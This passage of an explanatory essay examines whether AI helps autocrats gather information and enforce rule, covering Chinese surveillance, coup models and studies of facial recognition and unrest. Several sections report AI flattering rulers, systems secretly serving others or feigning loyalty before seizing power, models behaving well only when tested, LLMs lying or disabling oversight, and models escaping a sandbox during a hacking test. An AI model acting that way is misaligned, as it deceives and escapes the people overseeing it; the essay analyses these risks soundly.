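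Beijing has since shown more interest. In March 2025 discipline inspectors in the north-eastern city of Suihua used DeepSeek to analyse payments to the elderly and found that three recipients were dead, according to RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore. RSIS also describes a case in which DeepSeek traced bribes through 20 shell companies in 72 hours, a job that would have taken human investigators three months. In January 2026 the party's top anti-corruption body endorsed wider use of AI and big data, according to *AI, big data to be deployed to fight graft* (Yang, 2026) in China Daily.

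Soon afterwards eight central agencies told local governments to use AI to look for rigged bids in public tenders. Reuters' *China enlists AI to sniff out corruption in public bidding* describes an earlier success in Zhejiang province, where an AI system flagged several tenders and led investigators to Feng Jiang, an administrator of state assets who had taken bribes from bidders and got two and a half years in prison. A local investigator said there were too many tenders for people to check each one.

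Officials publicise the successes they think will impress, and these ones involve fairly minor figures. They still suggest that the retreat from Zero Trust was temporary. An LLM that can read a tender document also needs less preparation than Zero Trust, which required disciplinary officials to spend many hours labelling suspicious examples by hand.

### One screen for the whole country

Chinese planners have a more ambitious goal called "one-screen governance". In *China's AI-Powered Surveillance State*, Weber (2025) describes how data from cameras, phones and other sensors flow to command centres, where AI sorts them and senior officials watch the results. Cities built such systems first, often with incompatible software from different suppliers. These are now being joined into larger systems: one covers Beijing, Tianjin and Hebei province, with about 109 million people, and another covers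 Shanghai, Jiangsu and Zhejiang, with 174 million. Together they let the authorities monitor a fifth of China's population on two screens. News from Tibet still passes through layers of officials, but Weber expects a national command centre soon.

This appeals to the leadership because local officials can no longer play down a riot or exaggerate a success. Weber points out that cameras, unlike officials, have no promotion to gain from a false report. Cameras are good at recording what happens in the street, such as a crowd gathering outside a bank, but footage of a bulldozer on a farmer's field doesn't show that the land sale was fraudulent. They would therefore have missed most of the complaints in the leaked emails, which were about matters like illegal fees and land seizures.

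Leaders can also misjudge events that they observe accurately. In the autumn of 2024, students in Henan province began cycling at night from Zhengzhou to Kaifeng, about 65 kilometres away, to eat dumplings. According to Weber, the authorities watched for weeks with drones and cameras, but the size of the craze still surprised them. Tens of thousands of cyclists clogged the highway before officials abruptly banned the rides. The authorities had an accurate picture of the road but no good estimate of how many students would come the following week.

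Better information also exposes leaders to more blame. China's leaders have long tolerated complaints about local officials, partly because people who blame the county don't blame Beijing. Weber argues that a national system would make it harder to leave the blame with local officials, since citizens would assume that a government able to see everything knows about their problems and has chosen not to fix them. Pan and Chen's provincial leader, who prefers not to look so that he can plead innocence, would lose that excuse for the same reason.

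How much this matters depends on what citizens believe. A government could keep quiet about its new knowledge and go on blaming the county, but then it could not deter people by boasting that its cameras record everything. It could also use the information to fix more of the problems, which would probably make it more popular. Weber's point is strongest for grievances that the centre can see but does not intend to fix, such as a land seizure that funds the local government.

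Relying on a single information feed also removes a safeguard. Weber cites the political scientist Minxin Pei, who notes that the Chinese leadership keeps several rival security agencies partly to avoid depending on one source of information. If all the agencies work from the same feed, an error in it will reach the leader several times and look like confirmation. Gunitsky adds that the engineers who run such systems can decide what a ruler sees without anyone in the ruler's circle noticing.

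### Watching officials for disloyalty

The tools that detect theft by civil servants can also identify those who criticise the government. Nagawa (2026), in *Will AI Surveillance End Bureaucratic Autonomy?*, argues that civil servants help to protect democracy by delaying, leaking or refusing to carry out abusive orders. They can do this because politicians don't know exactly what officials think or do. AI is closing this gap because it can combine records once kept in separate systems, such as door passes, emails and personnel files. An illiberal leader can then find and punish large numbers of officials he considers disloyal. Nagawa draws on both democracies and autocracies, and wants stronger legal protection for civil servants.

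An autocrat who uses AI to find disloyal officials may lose information. An engineer who delays opening a dam may be disloyal, or may know that the dam isn't safe. A system that looks for slow work and unauthorised messages will flag both. If the ruler punishes both, the next engineer who finds cracks in a dam will open it on time and not report them.

A ruler could avoid some of this by using AI to look for theft but not dissent. Few autocrats would find that easy, especially when the official who warns that a dam is unsafe also tends to complain about the minister who built it. Surveillance of officials should therefore improve a ruler's knowledge of what machines can measure but make officials less willing to tell him the rest.

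### Could a central government know enough to run a country?

Even if AI gave the centre honest data about most things, the centre would still have to use the data sensibly. The economist Friedrich Hayek argued in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) that no central planner could, because much of the knowledge an economy runs on concerns particular times and places. A shipper knows which boat is leaving half empty, and a foreman knows which machine is about to fail. A ministry can't get this knowledge from statistics, because statisticians have to add together things that differ in quality and location, and those differences are often what matters.

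Hayek thought prices solved the problem. If a tin mine closes, tin gets more expensive, and thousands of manufacturers use less of it without needing to know that the mine closed. A planner would have to find out how much each of them could spare, and by then the situation might have changed.

Harari's case for centralised AI, as Farrell summarises it, is that a government can now collect vast amounts of data and use machine learning to work out what people want and how to manipulate them. LLMs make one part of this more convincing than it was in 2018. Hayek's statistician had to add things together because nobody could read a million separate reports. An LLM can read them all while the information is still useful, and can keep details like the half-empty boat that a total would lose, provided somebody has written them down or a sensor has recorded them.

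An AI that reads reports for the central government can still be misled by false ones. A manufacturer who buys tin at the market price has no reason to exaggerate how much he needs, because he has to pay for every tonne. If a ministry hands out tin on request, he and everyone else will ask for too much. The ministry's AI could check his stocks and past output, but he is better placed to judge what he could do with less. AI also helps local firms make decisions, so the relevant comparison is between a central government with AI and millions of separate decision-makers with AI.

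Most modern autocracies, including China, leave much of their economy to markets. They most want to centralise political information, and Farrell, Newman and Wallace expect AI to fail at this. Besides doctored data, the three warn of errors that reinforce themselves. Machine learning can perpetuate its own biases in any country, but in an autocracy few people dare to point this out.

The leaked emails suggest how this might happen. Suppose two counties are equally corrupt, but friends of the prefecture's leaders run one of them. Past reports show 20 cases in the unconnected county and only 5 in the connected one, because the prefecture hid the rest. A province trains an AI system on these reports and asks it where to send 25 inspectors. It assigns 20 to the unconnected county and 5 to the connected one. If each inspector finds one case, the new data will again show 20 and 5, and the system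 will look perfectly accurate every year.

An autocrat could correct the false picture in this example without a free press. If he sent inspectors to counties chosen at random, they would soon find that the connected county was as corrupt as the other. China's central authorities already make surprise visits to local governments, according to Pan and Chen. So politically important data doesn't always stay corrupt. The pollution monitors, for example, exposed a large lie about a figure that officials' careers depended on.

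Farrell and his co-authors look more convincing on matters where no second record exists, or where the ruler would rather not check. Satellite images can't show whether a general is loyal. Random inspections require the ruler to be willing to learn that a county run by his friends is corrupt, and he may need their support to stay in power. Because AI makes it easier to compare one record with another, it should leave rulers much better informed about pollution, public spending and construction, but only a little better informed about the people closest to them.

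### An AI courtier

A ruler won't read a million reports, so an AI system will probably summarise them for him, and its summaries could be as flattering as any courtier's. An LLM has no career to protect, but developers commonly train these models by having people rate their answers, and people tend to give higher ratings to answers that agree with them. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to ChatGPT within days because it had made the chatbot too flattering. The company partly blamed a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

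The same thing could happen in a palace without anyone intending it. Suppose the ruler's aides rate each morning's briefing and mark down the gloomy ones because they spoil his mood. The next version of the model, trained on those ratings, will write slightly more cheerful briefings. A harvest that is "well below plan" becomes one that "faces some challenges". Even if the underlying data is accurate, the ruler ends up as badly informed as if his governors had lied.

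A ruler can test an AI system in ways that would never work on a human adviser, who would soon guess what was going on. He could have two copies summarise the same files, telling one that the reader is the president and the other that the reader is a foreign bank deciding on a loan. If the president's version is rosier, the difference is a rough measure of the flattery. He could also give the system old files from a province that later suffered a disaster, with the names and dates changed, and see whether it warns of trouble. Recent models may sometimes detect such tests, but the ruler can repeat them thousands of times with different files.

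However, somebody has to run these tests and tell the ruler the results. Engineers who replaced a flattering model with an accurate one would be in the same position as Putkaradze's advisers. The country would seem to get much worse overnight and they would have to explain why, so they might prefer to leave the old model running. China's central government did accept a 35 percent jump in reported pollution, but it had ordered the new monitors itself and could blame the old figures on the cities. A ruler who had spent years praising his own AI system would find the correction harder to accept.

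## Can AI replace the people who carry out a ruler's orders?

Because generals, police and officials can disobey a ruler, he needs to know whether they are loyal. If machines that always obeyed did these jobs, he would not need to know. *Will AI Surveillance End Bureaucratic Autonomy?* argues that AI monitoring may make officials more afraid to delay orders or leak information. But the ruler still has to work out which of them would desert him in a crisis.

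In the model by Gehlbach and colleagues, troops always obey the ruler. Changing the model so that they might refuse gives an idea of how much their obedience is worth. The opposition values power at 1 and gives up 0.3 to mount a challenge, so once everybody knows that the ruler is unpopular, a challenge is worthwhile if the troops are more than 30 percent likely to refuse. While frightened crowds still cheer him, the opposition can't be sure that he is unpopular. In the most repressive of the three worked cases, there is a 49 percent chance that he is popular, and a challenge is worthwhile only if the troops are more than 59 percent likely to refuse.

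An army with a 40 percent chance of refusing orders would therefore protect the ruler only while people kept up the pretence. Machines with a 5 percent chance of refusing would protect him even after people dropped it.

### Why dictators appoint mediocre people

Rulers have often dealt with disloyalty by appointing people who aren't very good at their jobs. Able subordinates govern better but are also better placed to betray the ruler, which is called the loyalty-competence trade-off. Gehlbach credits Egorov and Sonin's *Dictators and Their Viziers* with the first model of it. As Sonin summarised the argument in *Why Yes Men Are So Incompetent* (The Moscow Times, 2013), competent subordinates tend to recognise a ruler's weaknesses and switch sides sooner, so a dictator usually prefers less competent people who will stay.

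In a hypothetical example, conspirators approach a minister with 100 plots over the years. With his help, 30 would succeed and 70 would fail, but he can't be sure which. He gains as much from joining a successful plot as he loses from joining a failed one, so he joins only if success looks more likely than failure.

| | Able minister, right about 90% of plots | Mediocre minister, right about 60% of plots |
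| --- | --- | --- |
| Strong plots he rates as strong | 27 of 30 | 18 of 30 |
| Weak plots he rates as strong | 7 of 70 | 28 of 70 |
| Chance that a plot he rates as strong succeeds | 79% | 39% |
| What he does when a plot looks strong | Joins it | Stays loyal |
| Plots that bring the ruler down | 27 | 0 |

The mediocre minister is loyal because he can't tell when betrayal would benefit him. If only 5 of the 100 plots were strong, the able minister would stay loyal too, since a plot he rated as strong would succeed only about a third of the time. So able ministers are safe only for a secure ruler, which matches Sonin's claim that rulers favour loyalty more as their hold on power weakens.

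Sonin's historical example is Hitler, who replaced professional generals with old Nazi Party colleagues in the last months of the war. He also applied the model to Russia, where people appointed to the Central Elections Committee lacked basic mathematical skills. But several ministers publicly criticised a law that members of parliament accepted in silence. Sonin thinks this is because ministers have too much responsibility to be completely incompetent. He picked these cases to fit his theory, and he calls the model a "toy model".

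Repression can make the trade-off worse. In a later model by Egorov and Sonin, repression reduces the threat to the ruler but raises what he stands to lose, so he values loyalty even more. They cite Mao's Great Leap Forward and Pol Pot's collectivisation drive as disastrous decisions that better-informed subordinates had no chance to prevent.

An AI system that was both able and loyal would end the trade-off, but giving human ministers an AI adviser might make the ruler less safe than he was before. If the adviser raised the mediocre minister's accuracy from 60 to 90 percent, the minister would govern better but would also be as dangerous as the able one. The ruler could try to read what his ministers asked the adviser, though a minister planning treason would presumably use a different one.

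### What enforcers refuse to do

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, makes a related argument in his essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, which Truex quotes. Autocracies need people to carry out their orders, Amodei writes, and "humans often have limits in how inhumane they are willing to be". He argues that an autocracy that used AI instead would not have such limits.

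Rulers' dependence on human enforcers seems to have limited their power, but only loosely. Romania's army changed sides only when Ceauşescu was about to fall, and officials in Xinjiang carried out mass internment. A soldier risks his life by refusing an order alone, but he may end up on the winning side if his whole regiment refuses with him. Human enforcers may therefore carry out almost any order in ordinary years and restrain a ruler mainly when he is already in trouble. Losing even that restraint would be a great loss to his opponents if machines replaced the enforcers.

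Automation could also change whom the ruler has to reward. Duck of Minerva's *Autonomous Weapons and Incentives for Oppression* (2016) starts from the idea that a leader needs the support of a "winning coalition" to stay in office and has to provide its members with goods in return. If machines let him repress these people cheaply and reliably, without a large police force or militia, he might no longer need to appease them. He could then replace some co-optation with repression, even inside the ruling group.

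### A workforce that obeys one person

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar take this reasoning furthest in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). They observe that even dictators rely on soldiers to use force, on civil servants to run the government and on a broad workforce to produce goods. This spreads power through society, because any of these groups can refuse to cooperate. Dictators also have to earn and maintain these people's loyalty.

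They then consider AI that surpasses the best human experts at tasks such as military planning and public administration, and that can control robots able to replace soldiers and manual workers. Somebody could make such a workforce loyal to one person. A head of state with a workforce loyal to him could seize power without persuading anyone to join him. Strikes and civil disobedience might achieve nothing, because AI would do the strikers' jobs. He could later replace the allies who had helped him, so he would not have to share power with them.

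Full automation may not be necessary. Davidson and colleagues point out that coups have succeeded with just a few battalions when the plotters kept other forces from intervening.

Nobody has to plan this from the start. In one scenario, a country buys AI-controlled robots to replace soldiers as tensions with a rival rise. The developers train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state but give no clear guidance on which comes first, so in some situations the robots will obey an illegal order.

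Davidson and colleagues don't expect AI systems to be slavishly loyal by default, because people will push for systems that follow the law, especially in armies and governments. That pressure should be much weaker where the ruler already controls the courts and the press.

The paper acknowledges that its argument depends on AI far more capable than what existed in April 2025. Replacing people in physical work is furthest off. The paper cites a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs about $18 an hour to run, which could fall below $1 with mass production, but adds that robots still need significant technical progress to match people at all tasks.

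Machines meant to obey a ruler could end up obeying someone else. A usurper has to win over at least some human soldiers, but he might not need any if he gained control of a machine army. Davidson and colleagues also warn that an AI system could secretly serve somebody other than the person who thinks he controls it, and that this could be very hard to detect. The ruler would then have to find out whom his machines really obey, just as he had to find out which of his ministers were loyal.

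They advise democracies to buy military AI from several independent suppliers and to let no single person direct enough of it to stage a coup. An autocrat could apply both rules to his generals but would be unlikely to apply the second to himself.

### What rulers have automated so far

News presenters are among the first people an autocracy has replaced with AI. In March 2022, two weeks after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Channel One editor Marina Ovsyannikova ran onto the set of the evening news with an anti-war sign. *The AI Autocrat* (Gunitsky and Schneier, 2026) contrasts her protest with an October 2024 interview in which Margarita Simonyan, the head of the Russian state network RT, said that a growing number of its presenters were not real people. According to Gunitsky, Simonyan was pleased that they needed no salary and that the police would never search their homes.

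Ovsyannikova, however, was an editor. Nobody can interrupt a generated newscast by running onto the set, but someone still has to choose what the artificial presenter reads out.

Other governments have announced more ambitious plans than they have carried out. The table draws on Gunitsky for the Emirates and Russia, and on Weber's October 2025 account for China.

| Place | Announcement or forecast | What exists |
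| --- | --- | --- |
| United Arab Emirates | The prime minister said in 2026 that AI agents would take over half of federal government operations within two years | A target for 2028 |
| Russia | The digital development minister said in 2025 that AI could replace half of all officials, "maybe slightly more" | Artificial presenters on RT |
| China, city management | Lenovo, a computer maker, introduced a system in which one AI "superagent" directs others and carries out decisions | Lenovo chose Wuyishan and Yichang as the first two cities; people still set the goals and approve crucial decisions |
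| China, police | Weber expects robots to start arresting dissidents | Police in a district of Hangzhou introduced a humanoid robot in March 2025; robots can identify suspicious behaviour but not arrest anyone |

We can't infer much about loyalty from the Emirati target, because a government could get a long way towards "half of operations" by automating licence renewals and visa forms, without replacing anyone the ruler feared. The Russian minister described what AI could do but didn't commit the government to doing it.

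The Lenovo system is closer to repression because it can act as well as advise. Weber imagines a police officer telling the superagent to prevent a protest from happening again. The superagent identifies everyone who took part, keeps them off public transport for two days and limits where their cars can go. Another agent messages the protesters' friends and relatives to mark the protesters as people to avoid. The protesters also have to spend an hour a day with a chatbot that mixes interrogation with political instruction, and the restrictions get harsher if they make no progress. Human officials step in only when something unusual happens. The whole scenario is hypothetical, but most of it would require only software and access to existing services.

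### Who makes the arrest?

The hard part for a regime may be acting on what AI finds. Lian (2026) argues in *Authoritarian AI's Last-Mile Problem* that seeing more doesn't ensure enforcement, because autocrats still rely on coercion and the people who carry it out can shirk, defect or disobey. Lian expects the costs to rise in ways that rulers don't foresee.

One such problem could arise if surveillance finds more offences than the police can handle. Suppose a city's police can visit 1,000 people a month. If they learn of 2,000 offences a month, they can deal with half of them. If AI raises that to 20,000, they can deal with one in twenty, and somebody has to decide which. Leaving the choice to local officers would bring back the favouritism and laziness that the system was supposed to remove. The regime could hire more police, but then it would depend on more people. AI could rank the offences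 by importance, which would help if the ranking was reasonably good.

China's experience so far supports Lian. Weber quotes Minxin Pei, who argues that millions of informers and spies, many of them unpaid, have done more than cameras or AI to help Beijing suppress dissent. Police officers inspect internet cafés to make sure they record customers' identity cards, and they check on dissidents in person. Pei thinks intimidation works best when a person knocks on the door. Weber agrees that the surveillance system has lacked physical means of enforcement, and that by itself it can mostly just block people from services. Even in prisons, where the state already has its opponents locked up, The Insider describes tests that use AI to watch inmates, with cameras monitoring their emotional state.

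However, a ruler can achieve a lot by blocking services. A dissident who can't buy a train ticket will probably miss a protest in another city, and no officer has to agree to stop her. Blocking services is much less useful against people who can walk to the protest, and it can't physically detain anyone.

Capable robots would answer Lian's objection more fully. The Chinese police maxim is "digital assistants, not digital deciders", and officers say that people are still better at managing crises and calming angry crowds. Weber doubts that this advantage will last, noting that machines already defuse bombs and that some people use chatbots as therapists. But an arrest in a crowded flat takes physical skill as well as conversation. Using lethal force takes less of both, so a ruler might have machines that could help him survive an uprising by firing on the crowd well before he had machines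 that could do a city's routine policing.

The transition could be dangerous for the ruler. A general who expects machines to replace him in five years has a reason to act against the ruler while he still commands soldiers. Local officials in China switched off Zero Trust, which only monitored them, and people with guns have more ways to resist being replaced.

### Depending on a few engineers

Another objection, from Gunitsky and Schneier, is that AI systems need engineers and data scientists to build, maintain and retrain them, and that a ruler can't judge this technical work himself. If he automates the jobs of many unreliable people, he comes to depend on a smaller group whom he understands even less. Gunitsky and Schneier call this group the "digital praetorians", after the guards who protected Roman emperors and sometimes chose new ones.

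These engineers could betray a ruler by doing very little. In June 2023, when the mercenary leader Yevgeny Prigozhin sent his troops towards Moscow, Putin relied on his security services to tell him what was happening. A future ruler might rely on software that sorts intercepted messages and camera footage. Engineers who had made a deal with his rival could let the alerts arrive a few hours late.

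Gunitsky finds evidence in how Russia treated its IT workers after February 2022, when many began to leave. The government deferred their conscription, exempted their firms from taxes and subsidised their mortgages. When Putin ordered mobilisation seven months later, IT workers got full waivers. Running any one system takes only a few engineers, but a regime can't tell in advance which ones it will need, so it has to keep them all. The concessions show that Russia thought programmers were hard to replace, but not that the Kremlin feared betrayal, since banks and arms factories need programmers as well.

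A small group also has advantages for the ruler, because he can pay its members lavishly and watch them closely. If any one of 20 engineers could disable the system, and each has a 1 percent chance of turning against him in a given year, the chance that at least one does so that year is about 18 percent. If every change needs approval from two engineers, at least two must turn to endanger him, and the chance of that is about 1.7 percent. These figures assume that the engineers decide independently, but colleagues who work together and share a grievance may not.

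He could also divide the work among rival teams, as China does with its security agencies. But Mehrl and Escribà-Folch cite the political scientist Sheena Greitens, who argues that the best way to organise security forces against a coup is the opposite of the best way to organise them against popular unrest. Rival agencies are hard to unite in a plot, but they are bad at sharing what they know about protesters. Three separate AI systems would have the same weakness unless they shared their data, which would bring back the risk of relying on a single feed.

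More autonomous AI would weaken this objection considerably. AI agents can already handle long software tasks, so a ruler could have one system inspect the engineers' changes and explain them to him in plain language. It would help if the inspecting system came from somewhere else, because otherwise the same engineers might have tampered with it. Gunitsky doesn't expect AI systems to run themselves in the foreseeable future, but mentions a prominent AI researcher who is convinced they soon will. If AI systems could repair and retrain themselves, the ruler might not need the engineers, but he would then have nobody who understood the system well enough to warn him if it went wrong.

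### Renting AI from abroad

Most autocracies can't build the strongest AI systems, so the AI that enforces their rulers' orders may be under foreign control. Even in China, private companies such as DeepSeek and Baidu build the leading models, and the Communist Party has to work through them. The American companies OpenAI and Oracle will operate the Emirates' flagship project, a giant data centre in Abu Dhabi. Gunitsky concludes that Washington will have some control over the system behind the Emirati government's automation plan.

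A ruler who relies on another country's AI model could suddenly lose access to it. As Schneier wrote in *The Guardian*, Anthropic released its Fable model on 9 June 2026, and three days later the US government used its export-control powers to bar all foreign nationals from it. Anthropic couldn't tell Americans from foreigners, so it shut the model off for everyone. According to Gunitsky, the order covered the company's two most advanced models and lasted until 30 June. A business could survive two and a half weeks without a chatbot, but a ruler whose police dispatch and censorship ran on the model might not, particularly during an uprising.

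Rulers have often accepted a similar risk by hiring foreign soldiers, partly because foreigners have few ties to local plotters or protesters. Byzantine emperors had their Varangian Guard. In 2011 Abu Dhabi's crown prince paid a company run by Erik Prince, an American military contractor, half a billion dollars to build a foreign battalion that could put down internal revolts. In Bahrain, foreigners form the rank and file of the police, army and security forces, according to *The Baloch Network behind Bahrain's Regime Stability*, published by the Middle East Institute at NUS.

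Foreign soldiers have an advantage over rented AI, though. They are in the country and the ruler pays them himself, so another government would find it hard to make them all stop working on the same day.

A ruler can prevent a supplier from switching off his AI by downloading a model and running it on his own computers. The best downloadable models are Chinese and are good enough to read petitions or sort camera footage. He would still need chips, electricity and people to keep the model running, and he would have to trust that its developers had not built in loyalties or biases of their own. Models that could maintain themselves would remove the need for local staff, but if he rented one, the supplier could still switch it off, however capable it was.

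### When the ruler loses control to the AI

Harari, who in 2018 expected AI to favour centralised power, has since warned that dictators have reason to fear it. In *Nexus* (2024) he argues that an AI would find it easier to take power in an autocracy than in a democracy, because it would have to manipulate only one suspicious man. His example is the Roman emperor Tiberius, who withdrew to the island of Capri. Sejanus, the commander of the Praetorian Guard, controlled what information reached Tiberius there, and so held much of the emperor's power.

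Harari imagines a security algorithm that wakes a dictator, warns him that his defence minister is about to kill him, and asks for permission to strike first. The dictator thinks the minister is his most loyal supporter. He risks becoming the algorithm's puppet if he believes it and being killed by the minister if he doesn't. He can't wait for proof, and the algorithm has replaced the people who might have checked its claim.

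The risk exists even if the AI does not seek to rule. Weber worries about patrol robots that learn to take shortcuts and ignore officers who seem to be slowing them down, and points to LLMs that have lied or disabled the mechanisms meant to oversee them. In July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of their isolated environment during a hacking test and attacked another AI company. Barath Raghavan and Schneier describe this as AI completing its assigned task in a way its controllers had not intended. A security system ordered to prevent unrest could similarly hide reports that might lead the ruler to relax a policy.

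Harari's warning gets stronger as AI becomes more autonomous, because the objections about engineers and enforcers no longer hold if a system needs no engineers and can make its own arrests. Nobody would be in a position to stop it. Gehlbach describes a model he is developing with Zhaotian Luo and Spencer Pantoja, in which a dictator's right-hand man can try to replace him. The model is about palace and military coups, but a sufficiently capable AI system would also fit its description of the subordinate. Davidson and colleagues consider a version of this in which a coup leader relies on AI systems that only pretend to share his goals. The coup might succeed for a while, until the systems took power themselves.

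A cautious ruler could keep people in charge of the most important decisions, as the Chinese police say they do, and accept that those people might betray him. He could also stage false uprisings to see whether his machines obeyed. But a system that could recognise a test might obey during it and still disobey in a real uprising. Years of obedience in quiet times would also be poor evidence of what the system would do in a revolt, just as years of applause were poor evidence of public support for Ceauşescu.

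## Has AI surveillance reduced unrest in China?

China is a good place to test whether AI surveillance reduces unrest, because it has about 700 million surveillance cameras, one for every two citizens, according to Weber, and its police were buying facial recognition years before LLMs became common. Researchers who compared places that bought a lot of facial recognition with places that bought little mostly find that it reduces unrest, at least the ordinary local kind. But it didn't prevent the protests of November 2022, which were probably the largest against the government since 1989.

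### Police buy facial recognition after protests

Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023), in *AI-tocracy*, matched records of unrest with records of local government purchases. They took the unrest records from GDELT, a database that software compiles from news reports around the world. It lists 9,267 events in China between 2014 and 2020, including protests, demands for aid or policy change, and threats such as a call for a boycott. They also searched almost three million government contracts from 2013 to 2019 and found 28,023 between facial-recognition companies and police forces or other security agencies. In one contract, a city police department in Heilongjiang province ordered a system that could cover at least 30 million people.

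When unrest in a prefecture rose by one standard deviation (a typical distance from the average), police purchases of AI rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter. Purchases had barely risen before the unrest, so the police seem to have been reacting to it. They also bought more high-resolution cameras.

It is hard to tell whether AI surveillance has reduced unrest in China. If the places with the most unrest buy the most AI, they may still have more protests than average afterwards, even if the AI prevents many. MIT News' *How an "AI-tocracy" emerges* quotes the economists as saying they "cannot directly estimate the effect" of the technology on unrest.

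### A test that uses the weather

Beraja and colleagues avoided this problem by using the weather, which the police can't influence. Rain can keep protesters at home, while extreme weather can cause hardship that brings them out. They took 18 weather measurements, such as rainfall, wind and thunder, and added whether there was unrest elsewhere in China that day. They then used a statistical procedure to select the combinations that best predicted unrest in each prefecture. Weather that favours unrest occurs in prefectures with a lot of police AI and in those with little. If the AI works, the same weather should produce less extra unrest where the police have more AI.

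AI surveillance has reduced unrest in China. If favourable weather brought 100 extra unrest events to a prefecture with an average amount of police AI, it would bring roughly 75 to a prefecture with one standard deviation more. The table compares this effect with those of three other things a prefecture might have more of. The percentages come from the article's basic estimates.

| One standard deviation more of | Cut in the extra unrest that favourable weather brings | Could the result be chance? |
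| --- | --- | --- |
| Police facial recognition | 25% | Possibly |
| Police facial recognition combined with cameras | 62% | Probably not |
| Facial recognition bought by other public bodies | 5% | Yes |
| Unrest in the previous quarter | 1% | Yes |

The first result is statistically significant only at the loosest of the usual thresholds, though it meets a stricter one once the economists control for differences in population, income and government revenue. The article describes the second effect as a halving, but its coefficients imply a somewhat larger reduction. Cameras without the software had no clear effect.

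The third row, which covers facial recognition bought by schools, hospitals and public banks, is the most useful check. If well-run prefectures simply tended to have both modern technology and little unrest, these purchases should also be associated with less unrest, but they hardly are.

AI cut the extra unrest that came with favourable weather by a quarter, not unrest overall. In average weather, prefectures with more police AI had almost the same amount of unrest as the others, and those with more AI and cameras combined had more. This may be because places with more unrest buy more equipment, which would hide a real reduction. The study can't separate that effect from the effect of the equipment itself.

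Local weather alone doesn't strongly predict local unrest, and the prediction depends on whether people are protesting elsewhere in the country. The study therefore measures how easily a wave of unrest reaches a prefecture when the local weather allows it. Unrest might spread less easily to prefectures with a lot of police AI for some other reason, such as a larger police force. Beraja and colleagues controlled for past police hiring and got nearly the same result, which makes a larger police force a less likely explanation.

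A second team found much the same pattern with different data. *Limited Deterrence, Strong Preemption*, a paper for a conference in August 2026, used computer vision to find cameras in 8.2 million street-view images and compared their locations with those of 136,330 protests. Cities with more facial recognition had fewer protests, especially where cameras were dense. Cameras alone reduced protests within about 200 metres, though some of those protests may have moved a block or two away, and they made no reliable difference to a city's total. The team argues that facial recognition does more because police can use it to identify organisers and stop them early. But the city-level result is a correlation, and it has the same problem that restive places buy more AI.

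### Fewer patrols, more software

Police departments hired fewer people in the year after they bought AI, and more of the new recruits got desk jobs. There is little other large-scale evidence that AI is replacing the human enforcers a ruler depends on. The change is small because it concerns new hires, and desk officers can still leak information or ignore what they see.

The purchases also helped the companies. Beraja and colleagues looked at firms whose first government contract came from the police in a prefecture with above-median unrest in the previous quarter. Within two years, these firms produced about ten more software products than they otherwise would have, an increase of 48.6 percent. Some of the extra software was for commercial customers, and the firms became three times as likely to start exporting. Contracts with other public bodies in the same places had a smaller effect.

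One likely reason is that the police gave the firms access to data as well as money. Repression makes a regime's data on opinions less reliable, but it does not have this effect on images of faces, which mass surveillance collects in large numbers. Beraja and colleagues describe a cycle in which unrest leads to police contracts, the contracts produce better software, and the software helps the police suppress unrest. However, they count new releases and major upgrades, most of which are small improvements. They also say their results do not mean that China owes its stability mainly to AI, or its AI industry mainly to repression.

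### What the news misses

Newspapers miss nearly all Chinese protests. For *Protest Event Analysis Meets Autocracy*, Göbel and Steinhardt collected records of 3,107 protests in Guangzhou, Shanghai and Chongqing between January 2014 and May 2016. Social media posts covered 93 percent of them, Chinese news outlets 1.3 percent and foreign news in English 0.8 percent. Half of the protests had about thirty participants or fewer, which helps explain why few journalists noticed.

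A source that misses most protests can still be useful if it misses about the same share everywhere. It would mislead if prefectures with more police AI were also better at keeping protests out of the news, because they would seem calmer than they were. Beraja and colleagues say that censors have generally not targeted reports of local unrest, but Margaret Roberts, who studies Chinese censorship, told the Humboldt Foundation (2023) that reports about local protests are the most censored of all. Still, the results were similar for protests, demands and threats, which censors probably treat differently, and the 2026 paper found its pattern in about fifteen times as many events. Differences in news coverage are therefore unlikely to explain the whole effect.

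Contracts are also an imperfect measure of surveillance. ChinaFile, which analysed tens of thousands of procurement notices, warns that purchases don't reliably show what officials install or how well they use it. If some of the software went unused, the systems that did run may have been more effective than the average suggests.

None of this shows that people became more content or that their rulers knew more. If facial recognition scares off workers who would have protested about unpaid wages, the workers are still unpaid and the government has lost a warning. The fear may also fade. Chen and Zhan (2025), in *Does Digital Surveillance Boost Citizen Compliance*, argue that surveillance makes people follow rules at first, but that the effect weakens as they get used to it and reassess the risk of disobeying.

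### From welfare to arrests

A government that knows who its opponents are may treat everybody else worse. *To Repress or to Co-opt* (Xu 2020) distinguishes radicals, who might organise a protest, from moderates, who might join one. Suppose a county has 10 radicals and 990 discontented moderates. If officials can't tell them apart, their best option is to build clinics and pay pensions for everyone, so that the moderates stay at home when the radicals call a protest. If surveillance identifies the 10 radicals, officials can lock them up and spend less on clinics.

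Xu tested this on the Golden Shield Project, a police surveillance system that the central government approved in 2001. Its first phase linked population databases to identity checks at hotels, internet cafés and ticket offices. If a blacklisted petitioner booked a train ticket to Beijing, the system alerted the local police, who sent officers to stop the trip. About 40 prefectures had finished this phase by 2005, well before the other 280 or so. A second phase added street cameras in roughly 660 pilot counties between 2008 and 2012.

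Xu compared changes in the early camera counties, which had completed the first phase, with changes in the other counties over the same years. Security spending rose by 3.6 to 11.6 percent more in the early counties, or about 29 million yuan per county. Their welfare spending grew by about 31 million yuan less than elsewhere, and their number of hospital beds also grew more slowly. Police in the early counties arrested about 0.1 more political activists per county each year, relative to an average of 0.13.

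The evidence on arrests is more convincing than the rest. Trends in the two groups of counties were almost identical before the cameras arrived, and the result holds without Beijing, Tibet and Xinjiang. The spending figures stop in 2007, only two years after the first systems were complete. Xu also identified the early prefectures from a list of those the police ministry had commended for excellent work, and they may have had ambitious police chiefs whose budgets would have grown anyway. Xu counts slower growth in grain and cotton output as a sign of reduced co-optation, but farm output could lag because cities were spreading over farmland.

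Most of this technology was simpler than AI. A database that recognises a blacklisted name at a ticket office needs no machine learning, and it finds only people whom the police already suspect. Xu's results suggest that better information about individuals leads to more arrests, but they don't show that the state had learned to find unknown opponents. By 2017 the gap in arrests had closed. Xu suggests that the police may have run out of dissidents to arrest, or that people had learned to hide. The data are consistent with both explanations, which have very different implications for how well informed the government was.

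### Xinjiang

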